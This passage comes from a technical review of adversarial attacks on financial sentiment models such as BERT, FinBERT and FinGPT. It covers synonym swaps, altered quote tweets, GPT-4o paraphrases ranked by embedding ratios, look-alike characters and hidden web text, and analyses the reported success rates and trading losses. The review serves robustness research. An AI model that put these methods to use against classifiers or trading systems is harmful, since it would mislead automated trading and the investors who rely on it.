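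The filters are less reliable in practice than in this example. Jin and colleagues report a case in which "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses a text about bankruptcy risk as a test case. Replacing "poor stability" with "pitiable stability" fooled one model, while the nonsensical "short stability" fooled four.

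### Other ways to choose the words

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) proposed an attack called PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It chooses a replacement for every word before it decides which words to replace first. For each word it tries all the synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and picks the one that causes the largest fall in the probability of the correct label, $\Delta P_i$. It also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, the fall when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The order of replacement follows the score

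$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\,\Delta P_i.$$

TextFooler can waste time on a word whose deletion strongly affects the classifier's output but whose synonyms have no effect. PWWS ranks such a word lower. $\Delta P_i$ largely determines the ranking because the saliency weights differ little. If the saliencies in the example were 0.53 for "declined" and 0.05 for "profit", the weight for "declined" would be only about 1.6 times the weight for "profit".

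PWWS improves on ordering words by saliency alone mainly by changing fewer words. On film reviews, Ren and colleagues used saliency alone to cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.6 to 9.6 percent, replacing 14.4 percent of the words. With PWWS, they cut it to 5.5 percent and replaced 3.8 percent of the words. They tested older types of network, not BERT.

PWWS also replaces names with other names of the same type. In financial text, swapping one company for another may leave the sentiment of a sentence unchanged, but a trading system would then assign the news to the wrong stock.

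BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it masks each word instead of deleting it. It then runs an ordinary BERT over the sentence and uses the words it predicts as most likely at each position as candidate replacements. The original word stays visible during this step, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well predict "dog".

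Substitutes suggested by BERT fit their context better than words from a fixed list, but they include opposites, since "profit rose" and "profit fell" are equally fluent. For sentiment tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues therefore use a dictionary to remove antonyms. This may not be enough for financial text, because "beat" and "met" are not antonyms, yet meeting a profit forecast is less positive news than beating it.

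In its developers' tests on AG News, a set of short news stories sorted by topic, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2 to 10.6 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for TextFooler. It also changed fewer words (15 percent, against TextFooler's 22) and needed fewer queries per text (213, against 357). But which attack does better depends on the limits set for them. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared several attacks on AG News under the same limits: at most 50 candidates per word, changes to at most 30 percent of the words, a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and no more queries than 50 times the number of words. Under these limits, TextFooler succeeded on 79.6 percent of the texts and BERT-Attack on 71.0 percent.

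Misspelling attacks alter letters rather than replace whole words. DeepWordBug generates several typing errors for each important word, and TextBugger combines misspellings with word replacements. A person usually recognises the misspelt word, but BERT splits it into unfamiliar pieces. TextBugger succeeded on 75.0 percent of the texts in the comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues. Ren and colleagues object that a spell check before the classifier can easily remove these misspellings. A spell check is simple to add for company filings, where errors are rare and conspicuous. On Twitter, it would have to correct errors without changing ticker symbols and company names.

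### TextFooler's original results

In 2019, Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The table gives their results for BERT and the attack success rate (ASR) on inputs that BERT originally classified correctly, calculated from its accuracy before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | ASR |
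|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 87% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 85% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 93% |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 87% |
| Fake News (true or fake articles) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 80% |

Most of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks words for replacement. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3 percent, compared with 11.5 percent under the full attack. Removing the sentence filter from the full attack had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy to 6.2 percent.

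Some of the successful attacks probably did not produce true adversarial examples, since replacing a fifth of a text's words can make it very odd. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a method of detecting such attacks, includes a news story in which an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter".

Jin and colleagues also observe that models with higher clean accuracy were generally harder to attack. On MR, the attack success rate was 96 percent for a convolutional network with 78.0 percent clean accuracy and 87 percent for BERT. But it was also 96 percent for a recurrent network with 80.7 percent clean accuracy, so only BERT was harder to attack. BERT also differs from the two older networks in size and pre-training, so its higher accuracy may not explain the difference.

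### The low figure for FinBERT

Given these results, the scores in the comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues are surprisingly low. TextFooler succeeded on only 6.1 to 8.7 percent of inputs to FinBERT, depending on the dataset and label. It succeeded on 9.1 to 12.3 percent of inputs to plain BERT, whereas Jin and colleagues had reached at least 80 percent. Most of the gap between the two studies' results therefore comes from differences between the studies themselves, and financial pre-training can explain only the few points between FinBERT and BERT.

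The choice of denominator for the attack success rate (ASR) cannot explain the gap between 7 and 85 percent. Liu, Li and colleagues divide by all inputs rather than only the correctly classified ones, which lowers their ASR. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 89 percent for a FinBERT on the full Financial PhraseBank. If the attacked model was about as accurate, the average ASR of 7.0 percent on PhraseBank becomes 7.9 percent when only correctly classified sentences are counted. The clean accuracy would have to be about 8 percent for the change of denominator to raise the ASR from 7 to 85 percent.

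A stricter definition of success is another possible explanation for TextFooler's low ASR, but the results on Stock Emotions are evidence against it. ChameleonAttack steers a model toward a chosen output, so Liu, Li and colleagues may have counted TextFooler as successful only when it produced one particular wrong label. This would have excluded many changed labels on datasets with more than two labels. Stock Emotions, a set of social media posts, has only two labels, bullish and bearish, so each post has only one possible wrong label. TextFooler's ASR on FinBERT was still only 6.3 to 6.8 percent on this dataset.

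Short sentences are not enough to protect a classifier either. The PhraseBank sentence about Orion's earnings has 21 words, close to the average of 20 in MR, where TextFooler made BERT mislabel 87 percent of the examples it had previously labeled correctly. Length would matter if the attack could change only a small share of the words. A 10 percent limit allows 21 changes in an average IMDB review but only two in the Orion sentence.

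Limits on the search could therefore have had a large effect, but only if they were much stricter than usual. Under the common limits that Li, Xu and colleagues set, TextFooler still succeeded on almost 80 percent of AG News texts. Similarly, the sentence filter blocked few successful attacks at the setting that Jin and colleagues used, although a higher threshold would block more.

Financial vocabulary may also leave the attack fewer options, because company names, figures and terms such as "EBIT" have few useful neighbours in a general embedding. All three datasets in the comparison are at least partly financial, so their results cannot isolate this effect. However, the effect would have to be very strong to explain the attack's low success rates there. Even with words picked at random, the attack by Jin and colleagues made BERT misclassify 21 percent of the MR texts and 14 percent of the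 AG News texts it had originally classified correctly. Both rates are higher than any the full TextFooler achieved against BERT in the financial comparison.

The most likely explanation is that Liu, Li and colleagues ran TextFooler under very tight limits or used a modified version. The main text of their paper does not give TextFooler's settings or identify the version of FinBERT, so a reader cannot check this. The 7 percent figure is weak evidence that FinBERT resists synonym attacks.

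### One changed word in a quote tweet

TextFooler requires the attacker to edit the classifier's input, but Twitter users cannot edit other people's tweets. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack for this situation. The attacker posts a quote tweet that repeats an existing tweet about a company with one word replaced, and the prediction model receives it along with all the genuine tweets.

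In their example, a user tweeted that the mining company BHP was spinning off some assets, with details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The attacker replaced "filled" with "exercised". Adding the altered tweet to the input changed the model's prediction for BHP's share price from up to down. The altered tweet is clumsy, but it closely resembles a relevant one, so a program that collects tweets about BHP would probably include it.

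The attacker has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a replacement, which Xie and colleagues treat as a constrained optimisation problem. Let $m_i = 1$ if the attacker quotes tweet $i$, $z_{ij} = 1$ if they change word $j$ in that tweet, and $u_{ijk} = 1$ if they replace it with synonym $k$. All other values are 0. In simplified notation, the problem is

$$\min_{m,z,u}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(C \cup C',\, P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le b_s,\quad \sum_j z_{ij} \le b_w,\quad \sum_k u_{ijk} = 1.$$

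Here $C$ is the set of genuine tweets from recent days, $C'$ is the set of added quote tweets, and $P$ is the past prices, which the attacker cannot change. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model $f$ gives the correct direction a lower probability. The budget $b_s$ limits the number of quoted tweets, and $b_w$ limits the number of changed words in each. Both were 1 in the main test. The attacker can add quote tweets only on the day of the prediction.

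With 10 tweets of 15 words and 10 synonyms per word, there are 1,500 possible quote tweets with one word replaced, few enough to try them all. With two such quote tweets, there are more than a million combinations. Xie and colleagues avoid this search by temporarily allowing fractions, such as 0.7 of one tweet and 0.3 of another. They can then calculate which small adjustments reduce the loss, repeat this for a few rounds, and keep the options with the highest values. The method has two versions, both white-box attacks. Joint optimisation adjusts the choices of tweet, word and replacement together. Alternating greedy optimisation picks the most damaging tweets and words by trial and uses the calculation only to choose the replacements.

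Xie and colleagues used 10,824 instances from the StockNet data, 1,408 of them for testing. They left out days when the price hardly moved. They attacked Stocknet, the model that Xu and Cohen released with the data, and two simpler recurrent networks, FinGRU and FinLSTM. The table compares the two versions of the attack with a random attack.

| Model | ASR, random attack | ASR, joint optimisation | ASR, alternating greedy |
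|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

The optimised attacks clearly beat random changes on Stocknet and FinGRU. On FinLSTM the advantage of joint optimisation was less than 5 points. When the attacker deleted a word instead of replacing it, the optimised attacks on FinLSTM did no better than random deletion, at around 12 percent.

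Larger budgets raised the attack success rate only slightly. Editing the genuine tweet, instead of adding an altered copy as a quote tweet, raised it a great deal, probably because a quote tweet leaves all the original evidence in place.

### What the design of the tweet study hides

An ASR of 17 percent seems modest beside TextFooler's 85 percent, but stock prediction starts from a much lower clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues attacked only the instances that each model had predicted correctly. As a result, every model's F1 score starts at 1, and Stocknet's falls to 0.84 under the joint attack, which looks like a good model with slight damage. They put the best accuracy in the field at only about 60 percent. If Stocknet is that accurate, its accuracy under attack is

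$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.168) \approx 0.50,$$

which is no better than tossing a coin when up and down are equally common. The attack breaks only a sixth of the correct predictions, yet it removes the model's whole advantage over chance.

This calculation assumes that the attacker changes only correct predictions. A real attacker could not do that, because nobody knows which predictions are correct until the next day's prices are known. With two labels, changing a wrong prediction makes it right, so if the attack also flipped 16.8 percent of the wrong predictions, accuracy would be 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.168, or about 57 percent, a loss of roughly 3 points instead of 10. An attacker who owns a share and wants the model to predict "up" would not need to know the correct answer, but the study did not measure how often an attack produced a chosen prediction.

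Xie and colleagues estimated the cost to an investor by simulating a portfolio that starts with 10,000 dollars. Each day it buys equal amounts of the shares the model expects to rise, and sells them the next day. With Stocknet as the model, quote tweets with one replaced word caused an additional loss of 3,200 dollars after about two years. The paper gives this as the difference between 75 and 43 percent, apparently the portfolio's final value without and with the attack, as a share of the starting amount. If so, the strategy lost a quarter of the money even with genuine tweets, and the total loss under attack was 5,700 dollars. The University of Illinois' *Research shows modified retweets could fool stock trader algorithms* gives 3,200 dollars as the total loss.

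A loss this large must have built up over many attacks, since the portfolio holds each share for only one day and often divides its money among several. The description of the strategy does not include trading costs. The simulation keeps market prices as they were in 2014 and 2015, so it measures the harm to one investor who relies on the model and does not test whether such tweets could move a share price.

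In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) use gradients to find changes in sentiment or market variables, rather than text, that would distort a trading model's forecasts and the resulting trades. This test can measure how much harm a false sentiment score would cause, but an attacker would still have to find wording that produces that score.

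## Rewriting whole sentences with a language model

An attacker can have a language model rewrite a whole sentence instead of replacing a few words. This allows changes that swapping synonyms can't make, such as putting last year's figure before this year's. Markus Leippold of the University of Zurich tried this on financial classifiers in 2023, and again in 2024 with Aysun Can Turetken. BERT-type models withstood the 2023 attack but not the 2024 one.

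### GPT-3 against word lists

Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment Spin*, used GPT-3 to rewrite negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank so that classifiers based on word lists would misclassify them. This worked for close to 99 percent of the sentences. Context-aware classifiers such as BERT remained robust.

Leippold attacked word lists because finance researchers still use them widely, largely for their transparency. Anyone can look up why a list gives a text a certain score, so an attacker can learn exactly which words to avoid. Cao and colleagues had already found that companies with many machine readers avoid such words in their filings. A language model makes this kind of rewording quick and cheap.

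In the invented sentence "The company made a loss because demand declined", both "loss" and "declined" are on Loughran and McDonald's negative list, so a program that counts listed words labels the sentence negative. A language model could rewrite it as "Costs were higher than revenue because customers bought less". The program now finds no negative words and returns neutral. If the new sentence begins "Despite strong efforts by the sales team", the program finds one positive word, "strong", and returns positive. An investor would still see that the company lost money. A synonym attack would be unlikely to produce either version, because "loss" has few one-word replacements that fit.

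How to interpret Leippold's 99 percent attack success rate depends on which sentences it counts. Even without an attack, Loughran and McDonald's word lists identify only 16 percent of the negative sentences in the unanimous PhraseBank set. If the rate covers all negative sentences, many of the successes may have needed no rewriting. If it covers only sentences that the word list first labelled correctly, GPT-3's rewrites changed almost every correct label to a wrong one.

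### Choosing among GPT-4o's paraphrases

*An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, Can Türetken's master's thesis from July 2024, introduced an attack that takes the target classifier into account. Turetken and Leippold presented the attack in *Battle of Transformers*, a working paper from November 2024 that the *Journal of Banking & Finance* published in 2026. They attacked a FinBERT model and FinGPT on the PhraseBank, Twitter Financial News Sentiment and SEntFiN test sets. The detailed figures below and most details of the procedure come from Johnsen's review of the published paper, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*.

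For each sentence, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases that should keep the meaning and the facts. The attacker then compares each paraphrase with the original in two embeddings, one from GPT-4o and one from the target. An embedding here is a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence. The attacker wants a paraphrase that is close to the original in GPT-4o's embedding but far from it in the target's. With cosine similarity as the measure of closeness, the score for a paraphrase $x'$ of a sentence $x$ is

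$$R(x') = \frac{\cos\big(g(x),\, g(x')\big)}{\cos\big(t(x),\, t(x')\big)},$$

where $g$ is GPT-4o's embedding and $t$ is the target's. The attacker ranks the paraphrases by this ratio and has GPT-4o check whether the best ones keep the sentiment of the original. The attack tries only the top three, because going further down the list adds very little.

One of Johnsen's examples is "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million". Suppose GPT-4o's paraphrases include these four. The paraphrases and the similarity values are hypothetical.

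| Paraphrase | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, FinBERT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After EUR 566 million, operating profit came to EUR 515 million | 0.93 | 0.58 | 1.60 |
| Operating profit reached EUR 566 million, compared with EUR 515 million before | 0.95 | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Operations went well for the company | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Operating profit climbed 10 percent, from EUR 515 million to EUR 566 million | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

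The paraphrase with the highest ratio swaps the two figures, so profit now falls. Such a swap may barely change the embedding, so the attack needs the separate sentiment check. GPT-4o should reject this paraphrase and accept the one with "reached". The attack succeeds if FinBERT labels the accepted paraphrase neutral.

The example also exposes a weakness of the ratio. "Operations went well for the company" has lost all the figures, but it ranks above the most faithful paraphrase because FinBERT's similarity is so low. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid this problem in their mathematical version of the attack. They set a maximum distance $\eta$ in the reference embedding and look for the largest shift in the target's:

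$$\max_{x'}\ \|t(x') - t(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|g(x') - g(x)\| \le \eta.$$

A minimum similarity of 0.90 would have the same effect in the table, removing the vague sentence and keeping the other three.

Neither formula accounts for the label, and a large shift in the embedding does not always change the label. Using a linear approximation of Araci's FinBERT, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari estimated that, for a typical PhraseBank sentence, the largest shift paraphrasing could cause in any direction was about five times the largest in the direction that changes the label. An attacker who ranked paraphrases by FinBERT's label probabilities might therefore do better than one who uses the ratio.

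The accuracy of the sentiment check depends on GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o has an accuracy of 81 percent on PhraseBank in FinLoRA's *general result* table, which compares language models on financial tasks. Deciding whether two versions of a sentence have the same sentiment is probably easier than labelling one, but some of the accepted paraphrases may have changed the correct label.

### What access the attack needs

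Turetken and Leippold call the attack white-box, while Johnsen calls it black-box. It is white-box in the sense used here because the ratio's denominator requires the target model's internal embedding of each sentence. A service that returns only labels or probabilities does not reveal that embedding.

But the attacker needs much less than in most white-box attacks. ChameleonAttack, for example, uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the model's output. Can Türetken's method needs no gradients, no correct labels for the sentences, and no specially trained attack model. Anyone who can download FinBERT and run it on a sentence can get the embedding.

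An attacker facing a private classifier can either skip the ratio and submit the paraphrases one at a time until the label changes, or choose a paraphrase with a public FinBERT and hope that it also changes the private model's label. The first option is a true black-box attack but may take 25 queries per sentence.

### Results on three test sets

| Model | Clean accuracy, PhraseBank | Accuracy under attack, PhraseBank | Relative drop | Flip rate, PhraseBank | Flip rate, Twitter | Flip rate, SEntFiN |
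|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.2% | 71.0% | 27% | 30% | 54% | 50% |
| FinGPT | 99.2% | 78.5% | 21% | 22% | low 40s | low 40s |

The accuracies and flip rates come from Johnsen, and the relative drops are calculated from them. A second review of the same study, Klement's *tripping up sentiment indicators*, reports similar figures, with the attack typically changing about 40 percent of the labels and reducing accuracy by about 20 percent.

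FinBERT's flip rate on PhraseBank is 30 percent, slightly higher than its 26-point loss of accuracy. FinBERT mislabelled only 2.8 percent of the sentences before the attack, so changes from one wrong label to another cannot account for the whole difference. A few wrong labels must have become right. This is possible because the attack does not use the correct labels, so it also alters sentences that the model already gets wrong.

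The difference could be much larger on the other two test sets. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 tweets correctly and an attack changes 54 of its labels. If 33 correct labels become wrong, 10 wrong ones become correct, and 11 change from one wrong label to another, accuracy falls 23 points, from 60 to 37 percent, which is less than half the flip rate. The 54 percent flip rate for FinBERT on Twitter therefore does not mean that the attack made 54 percent of its correct labels wrong.

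### PhraseBank as training data

Both models were trained on PhraseBank sentences, so their clean accuracy on PhraseBank partly reflects sentences they have already learned and does not measure how well they label new text.

Previous exposure to the test sentences probably makes little difference to FinBERT's figure. Johnsen does not say which FinBERT it was, but 97.2 percent is almost exactly what Araci reported for the unanimous subset, using sentences held out of training. If Turetken and Leippold used that model and subset, exposure can have added very little. It may have added more to FinGPT's figure. FinLoRA lists FinGPT's accuracy on PhraseBank as 86.5 percent, nearly 13 points below the 99.2 percent in Johnsen's review. Some of that gap could come from a different version of FinGPT or from the inclusion of sentences on which the annotators disagreed.

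Measuring clean accuracy on familiar sentences also makes the drop in accuracy under attack harder to interpret. Part of the drop may occur with any new wording, and the rest occurs because the attacker picks the most damaging wording. Johnsen attributes the drop mainly to new wording and concludes that the benchmark measures "consistency with a specific phrasing" rather than robustness to language. Klement similarly warns that the models are extremely sensitive to small changes in how a journalist writes.

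Ordinary rewording seems to do much less damage. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested four random paraphrases per sentence, generated with Turetken and Leippold's method, and at least one of them changed the label for only about 11 percent of the sentences. A single random paraphrase therefore changes the label in roughly 3 to 11 percent of cases. The rate is 11 percent if the same sentences fail with every paraphrase, and a quarter of that if only one of the four causes each failure.

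With randomly picked paraphrases, it took 25 per sentence to change about 31 percent of the labels. Turetken and Leippold tried only the three with the highest ratios and still reduced FinBERT's accuracy by 27 percent of its clean value. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different reference embeddings and possibly different sentences, but it suggests that the ratio is a useful guide despite its flaws.

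These estimates apply to sentences from the model's own training set. FinBERT may classify unfamiliar text with less confidence, which would make its labels easier to change. The flip rates of 54 percent on Twitter and 50 percent on SEntFiN are consistent with this. But tweets and headlines also differ from PhraseBank sentences in style and length, so the higher rates do not prove that unfamiliarity is the cause.

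### Numbers, shrinking losses and trigger words

According to Johnsen, three kinds of mistake recur in the successful attacks, one of which involves comparisons between numbers. An investor who reads that profit was 515 million euros and is now 566 million can see that it rose. FinBERT and FinGPT seem to rely instead on words such as "rose", "fell", "up" and "down", so they can miss the comparison when a paraphrase puts the earlier figure first or replaces "rose to" with "reached".

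Missing directional words cannot be the whole explanation. In one of Johnsen's examples, a model can label the paraphrase "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" neutral, even though it contains both "increased" and "up". The paraphrase lacks only the original's "10 percent", which may have been an important cue.

FinBERT also mislabels some news about shrinking losses. It correctly labels the news positive when a company's net loss "narrowed", but negative when the loss "fell" or "dropped", although the news is equally good. Changing that one verb is enough to flip the label, so the attack doesn't need to rewrite the whole sentence here. Araci's FinBERT made the same kind of error on an unaltered sentence about a shrinking pre-tax loss, so the attack exploits a weakness that also lowers clean accuracy.

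The remaining mistake comes from a single word. A forecast that sales will be between 950 million and 1 billion euros is neutral if the text gives nothing to compare it with. When "be between" is reworded as "fall between", FinBERT labels the forecast negative, although "fall" here only means that sales will be within that range. A hurried reader might make the same mistake, so this adversarial example is less convincing than the one about the shrinking loss.

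All three mistakes suggest that the models rely more on individual words than on what the sentence means for the company. But these are selected examples, so they do not show how common each mistake is. Researchers could test the explanation by writing many pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb, such as "the loss narrowed" and "the loss fell", and counting how often the label changes.

### FinGPT's drift to neutral

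FinBERT and FinGPT tend to produce different wrong labels. FinBERT's labels move between positive and neutral in both directions at similar rates, but Johnsen also reports that over 20 percent on PhraseBank flip from positive to negative. FinGPT's labels mostly move from positive to neutral, as happened to 35 percent of its positive labels on Twitter and 36 percent on SEntFiN, while fewer than 11 percent went from positive to negative. Johnsen attributes the shift toward neutral to FinGPT's broader training on several tasks. That explanation is hard to test with only two models, which also differ in size and architecture.

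Can Türetken's thesis gives some indirect support for the difference between the models. It reports mean absolute errors of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If these figures compare the labels before and after the attack, subtracting the flip rate gives the share of all inputs whose labels were reversed, because a reversal counts twice as much as a one-step change. With the highest flip rates in Johnsen's review, that share is about 13 percent for FinBERT (0.67 − 0.54) and roughly 6 percent for FinGPT. These estimates are rough because the thesis and the published paper may rest on different test runs.

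Johnsen considers FinGPT's errors much less harmful to a trading fund, since most of them only cancel a trade. However, the reversals can still cost more in total than the missed trades. Suppose that under attack, FinGPT labels 35 out of 100 positive tweets neutral and 10 negative. If a missed trade costs one unit and a reversal costs five, the missed trades cost 35 units and the reversals cost 50.

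Whether anyone could profit from these errors depends on who writes the text and which label they want. Klement points out that funds usually feed their models real tweets and official news, so an outsider would have to break into the feed. A company can reword its own press releases, but it would want bad news to be labelled neutral or good, and the ratio does not favour any particular label. FinGPT's most common error, labelling good news as neutral, would work against the company. To get the label it wants, the company would have to run the paraphrases through the classifier and keep only those that help.

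### Why BERT-type models withstood the earlier attack

Leippold's 2023 result for BERT-type models is compatible with Turetken and Leippold's later result because the attacks differ. Leippold designed the 2023 attack against word lists and then tried it on BERT, which makes it a transferred attack. Turetken and Leippold's attack targets each model directly, using the model's own embedding to choose the paraphrase.

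A transferred attack can only give a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is. Let $h_f(x')$ be 1 if the altered text $x'$ makes classifier $f$ err and 0 if it does not, and let $x'_g$ be the version that an attacker chose to fool another classifier $g$. If both attackers can choose from the same set $A(x)$ of altered versions, then

$$h_f(x'_g) \le \max_{x' \in A(x)} h_f(x').$$

The left side is the result of the transferred attack, and the right side is the result of the best possible attack on $f$ itself. If the transferred attack fails, another version in the set may still succeed.

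The same rewrite can affect two classifiers very differently when they have different weaknesses. A word list misses the bad news in "Costs were higher than revenue because customers bought less" because the sentence contains no listed words, but a model that processes the whole sentence still has clear evidence of it. Rewriting a sentence as "The net loss fell" can switch FinBERT's label from positive to negative, but it does not change the output of a program that counts words from Loughran and McDonald's list, because the word "loss" in the original had already led the program to label it negative.

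The two attacks differed in their language model as well as their target. GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-3 and may write better paraphrases. Researchers could separate the two effects by having GPT-3 write 25 paraphrases per sentence and using FinBERT's embedding to choose among them. Either way, a fund that replaces its word list with FinBERT gains protection against press releases that merely avoid listed words, but not against a company that tests its drafts on FinBERT.

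## Hidden characters, hidden text and appended text

The attacks described so far change words that people can read, so the attacker has to preserve each sentence's meaning. An attacker can avoid this restriction by changing only what the computer receives, using look-alike letters from another alphabet or invisible text on a web page. ChameleonAttack instead leaves the original sentence unchanged and adds visible text that the attacker has optimised against the classifier.

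### What the program receives

Unicode, the standard for encoding text, assigns each character a number called a code point. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of the letter "a" look identical in most fonts but have different code points. *Data interference* (2025) calls such characters homoglyphs and notes that they can disrupt machine translation and hate speech detection.

If someone writes "Tesla" with a Cyrillic "e", a person still sees the company's name, but a program that searches for "Tesla" does not find it, because one of the five code points is different. A BERT-type classifier splits the altered name into unfamiliar pieces, as it does with a misspelt word.

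According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), the most popular large language models can often work out which character the attacker replaced, but most of them failed to recognise one look-alike of the digit 7 that people read easily. In financial text, such a digit could hide the size of a profit from the model.

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues attacked language-processing systems with look-alike letters, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete text. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) found that look-alike letters also affect text-to-image models.

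Hidden text relies on page markup, the instructions in a web page's file that control how a browser displays the content. Some of these instructions make a passage invisible. A program that collects headlines usually takes the text straight from the file without displaying the page, so it can pick up the invisible words too.

Hidden text can mislead a classifier without exploiting any weakness in it, unlike look-alike letters, which exploit the limits of a program's vocabulary. If a headline about record sales contains a hidden clause about heavy losses, the classifier reads the clause, and a person who could see it might also call the headline negative. The error occurs earlier, when the text is collected, so a classifier with higher clean accuracy may be just as easy to mislead.

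### Altered headlines in a simulated trading system

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov tested both tricks on a trading system they built for the purpose. The system trades shares in ten large US companies, including Nvidia and Tesla. It first matches each headline to one of these companies, or to none, and then gives the headline a sentiment score between −1 and 1.

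For each company, the system averages the day's scores and then takes the mean of the last seven daily averages, $\bar{s}_t$. It combines this with $\Delta_t$, the price change that a separate model forecasts for the next day:

$$\Sigma_t = w_p\,\Delta_t + w_n\,\bar{s}_t, \qquad w_p + w_n = 1.$$

If $\Sigma_t$ is above a threshold, the system buys the share. If $\Sigma_t$ is below the negative of that threshold, the system shorts it. Otherwise, the system holds cash. The orders go through when the market opens the next day.

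Rizvani and colleagues ran the system on past prices and headlines from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with 1 million dollars and including trading costs. It earned 19.22 percent over the 14 months with unaltered headlines. A version that used only the price forecasts earned 7.9 percent.

The attacker in this study is outside the trading system and does not know its models. They know one company whose shares the system trades and can alter that company's headlines on a single day. Rizvani and colleagues tried every combination of company and day that had headlines, rerunning the whole simulation each time.

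### Look-alike letters and company matching

After the attacker replaced letters in the company names, the system failed to match 5,957 of 6,012 headlines (99.1 percent). The attack did not cause all of these failures, because the system had correctly matched only about 90 percent of the unaltered headlines. But it broke about 99 percent of the matches that had been correct, reducing matching accuracy to 0.9 percent.

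It is unclear which model made these matches. Rizvani and colleagues list the result under FinBERT, but they describe prompting a model to act as a financial analyst and name one of the ten companies. A FinBERT sentiment classifier cannot name a company, since it only outputs probabilities for positive, neutral and negative. Another language model may have done the matching, or FinBERT may have had an extra component. The version of FinBERT is also uncertain, because Rizvani and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Huang, Wang and Yang but list Araci's ProsusAI model in their settings.

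The 99.1 percent figure therefore provides little information about FinBERT as a sentiment classifier. In the study's example of nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024, the system matched eight to Nvidia before the attack and none afterwards, yet all nine sentiment scores kept their sign, and the largest change was 0.22. This is not strong evidence of robustness, because the attacker altered only the company's name, which usually carries little sentiment. Look-alike letters in a word such as "fell" might have a larger effect.

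### Hidden text and sentiment

In the other attack, Rizvani and colleagues added a short hidden phrase about losses and layoffs to each headline. This reversed the sentiment of 65.6 percent of all headlines. The success rate on positive headlines must have been higher, because the total includes headlines that were already negative, which the phrase could only make more negative. In the Nvidia example, all seven headlines with positive scores became negative, and the other two fell from −0.29 to −0.96.

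The day's average for Nvidia fell from 0.50 to −0.89. Because the system uses a seven-day mean, this lowered $\bar{s}_t$ by about 0.2 for a full week. The look-alike attack left no matched headlines to average on that day. If the system counts such a day as zero, $\bar{s}_t$ falls by only about 0.06.

### The effect on returns

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 99.1% of headlines unmatched | 65.6% of headlines reversed |
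| Mean change in final return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Mean change when the attacker altered Nvidia headlines | −1.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Largest loss | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

Hidden text did more damage than look-alike letters when the attacker targeted Nvidia, but slightly less on average across the ten companies. For both attacks, the largest loss came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, which reduced the return over the 14-month simulation from 19.2 to about 1.5 percent. Rizvani and colleagues' summary describes this drop of about 18 points as a fall in annual return, but the yearly rate fell by about 15 points.

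An attacker could not have known in advance that this was the best day to attack. One day later, look-alike letters in Nvidia headlines would have increased the fund's final return by 4.6 points. The mean is therefore a better guide than the largest loss to what an attacker could expect.

Even the mean losses are surprisingly large. Adding news to the price forecasts raised the return by 11.3 points over ten companies and 14 months. If each day's headlines contributed roughly equally to this gain, losing one company's headlines for one day would lower the return by a small fraction of a point, not 3.67 points. In the worst case, the system did worse than the version that used no news.

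Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to a cascade, in which one changed decision affects how the system allocates its money later. But a cascade might be expected to raise the return about as often as it lowers it, and hidden text lowered it in 77.3 percent of the trials. The unaltered run may have been unusually lucky, so that almost any disturbance made the result worse. Running thousands of trials does not settle the question, because they all use the same price history and are compared with the same unaltered run.

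The study has other limits. The ten companies receive heavy news coverage, and the simulated trades do not move market prices. The models also received the altered headlines without any input cleaning, which could have removed the changes. Rizvani and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other trading systems. They repeated the tests with nine other language models, and most were also vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

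### How ChameleonAttack finds the added text

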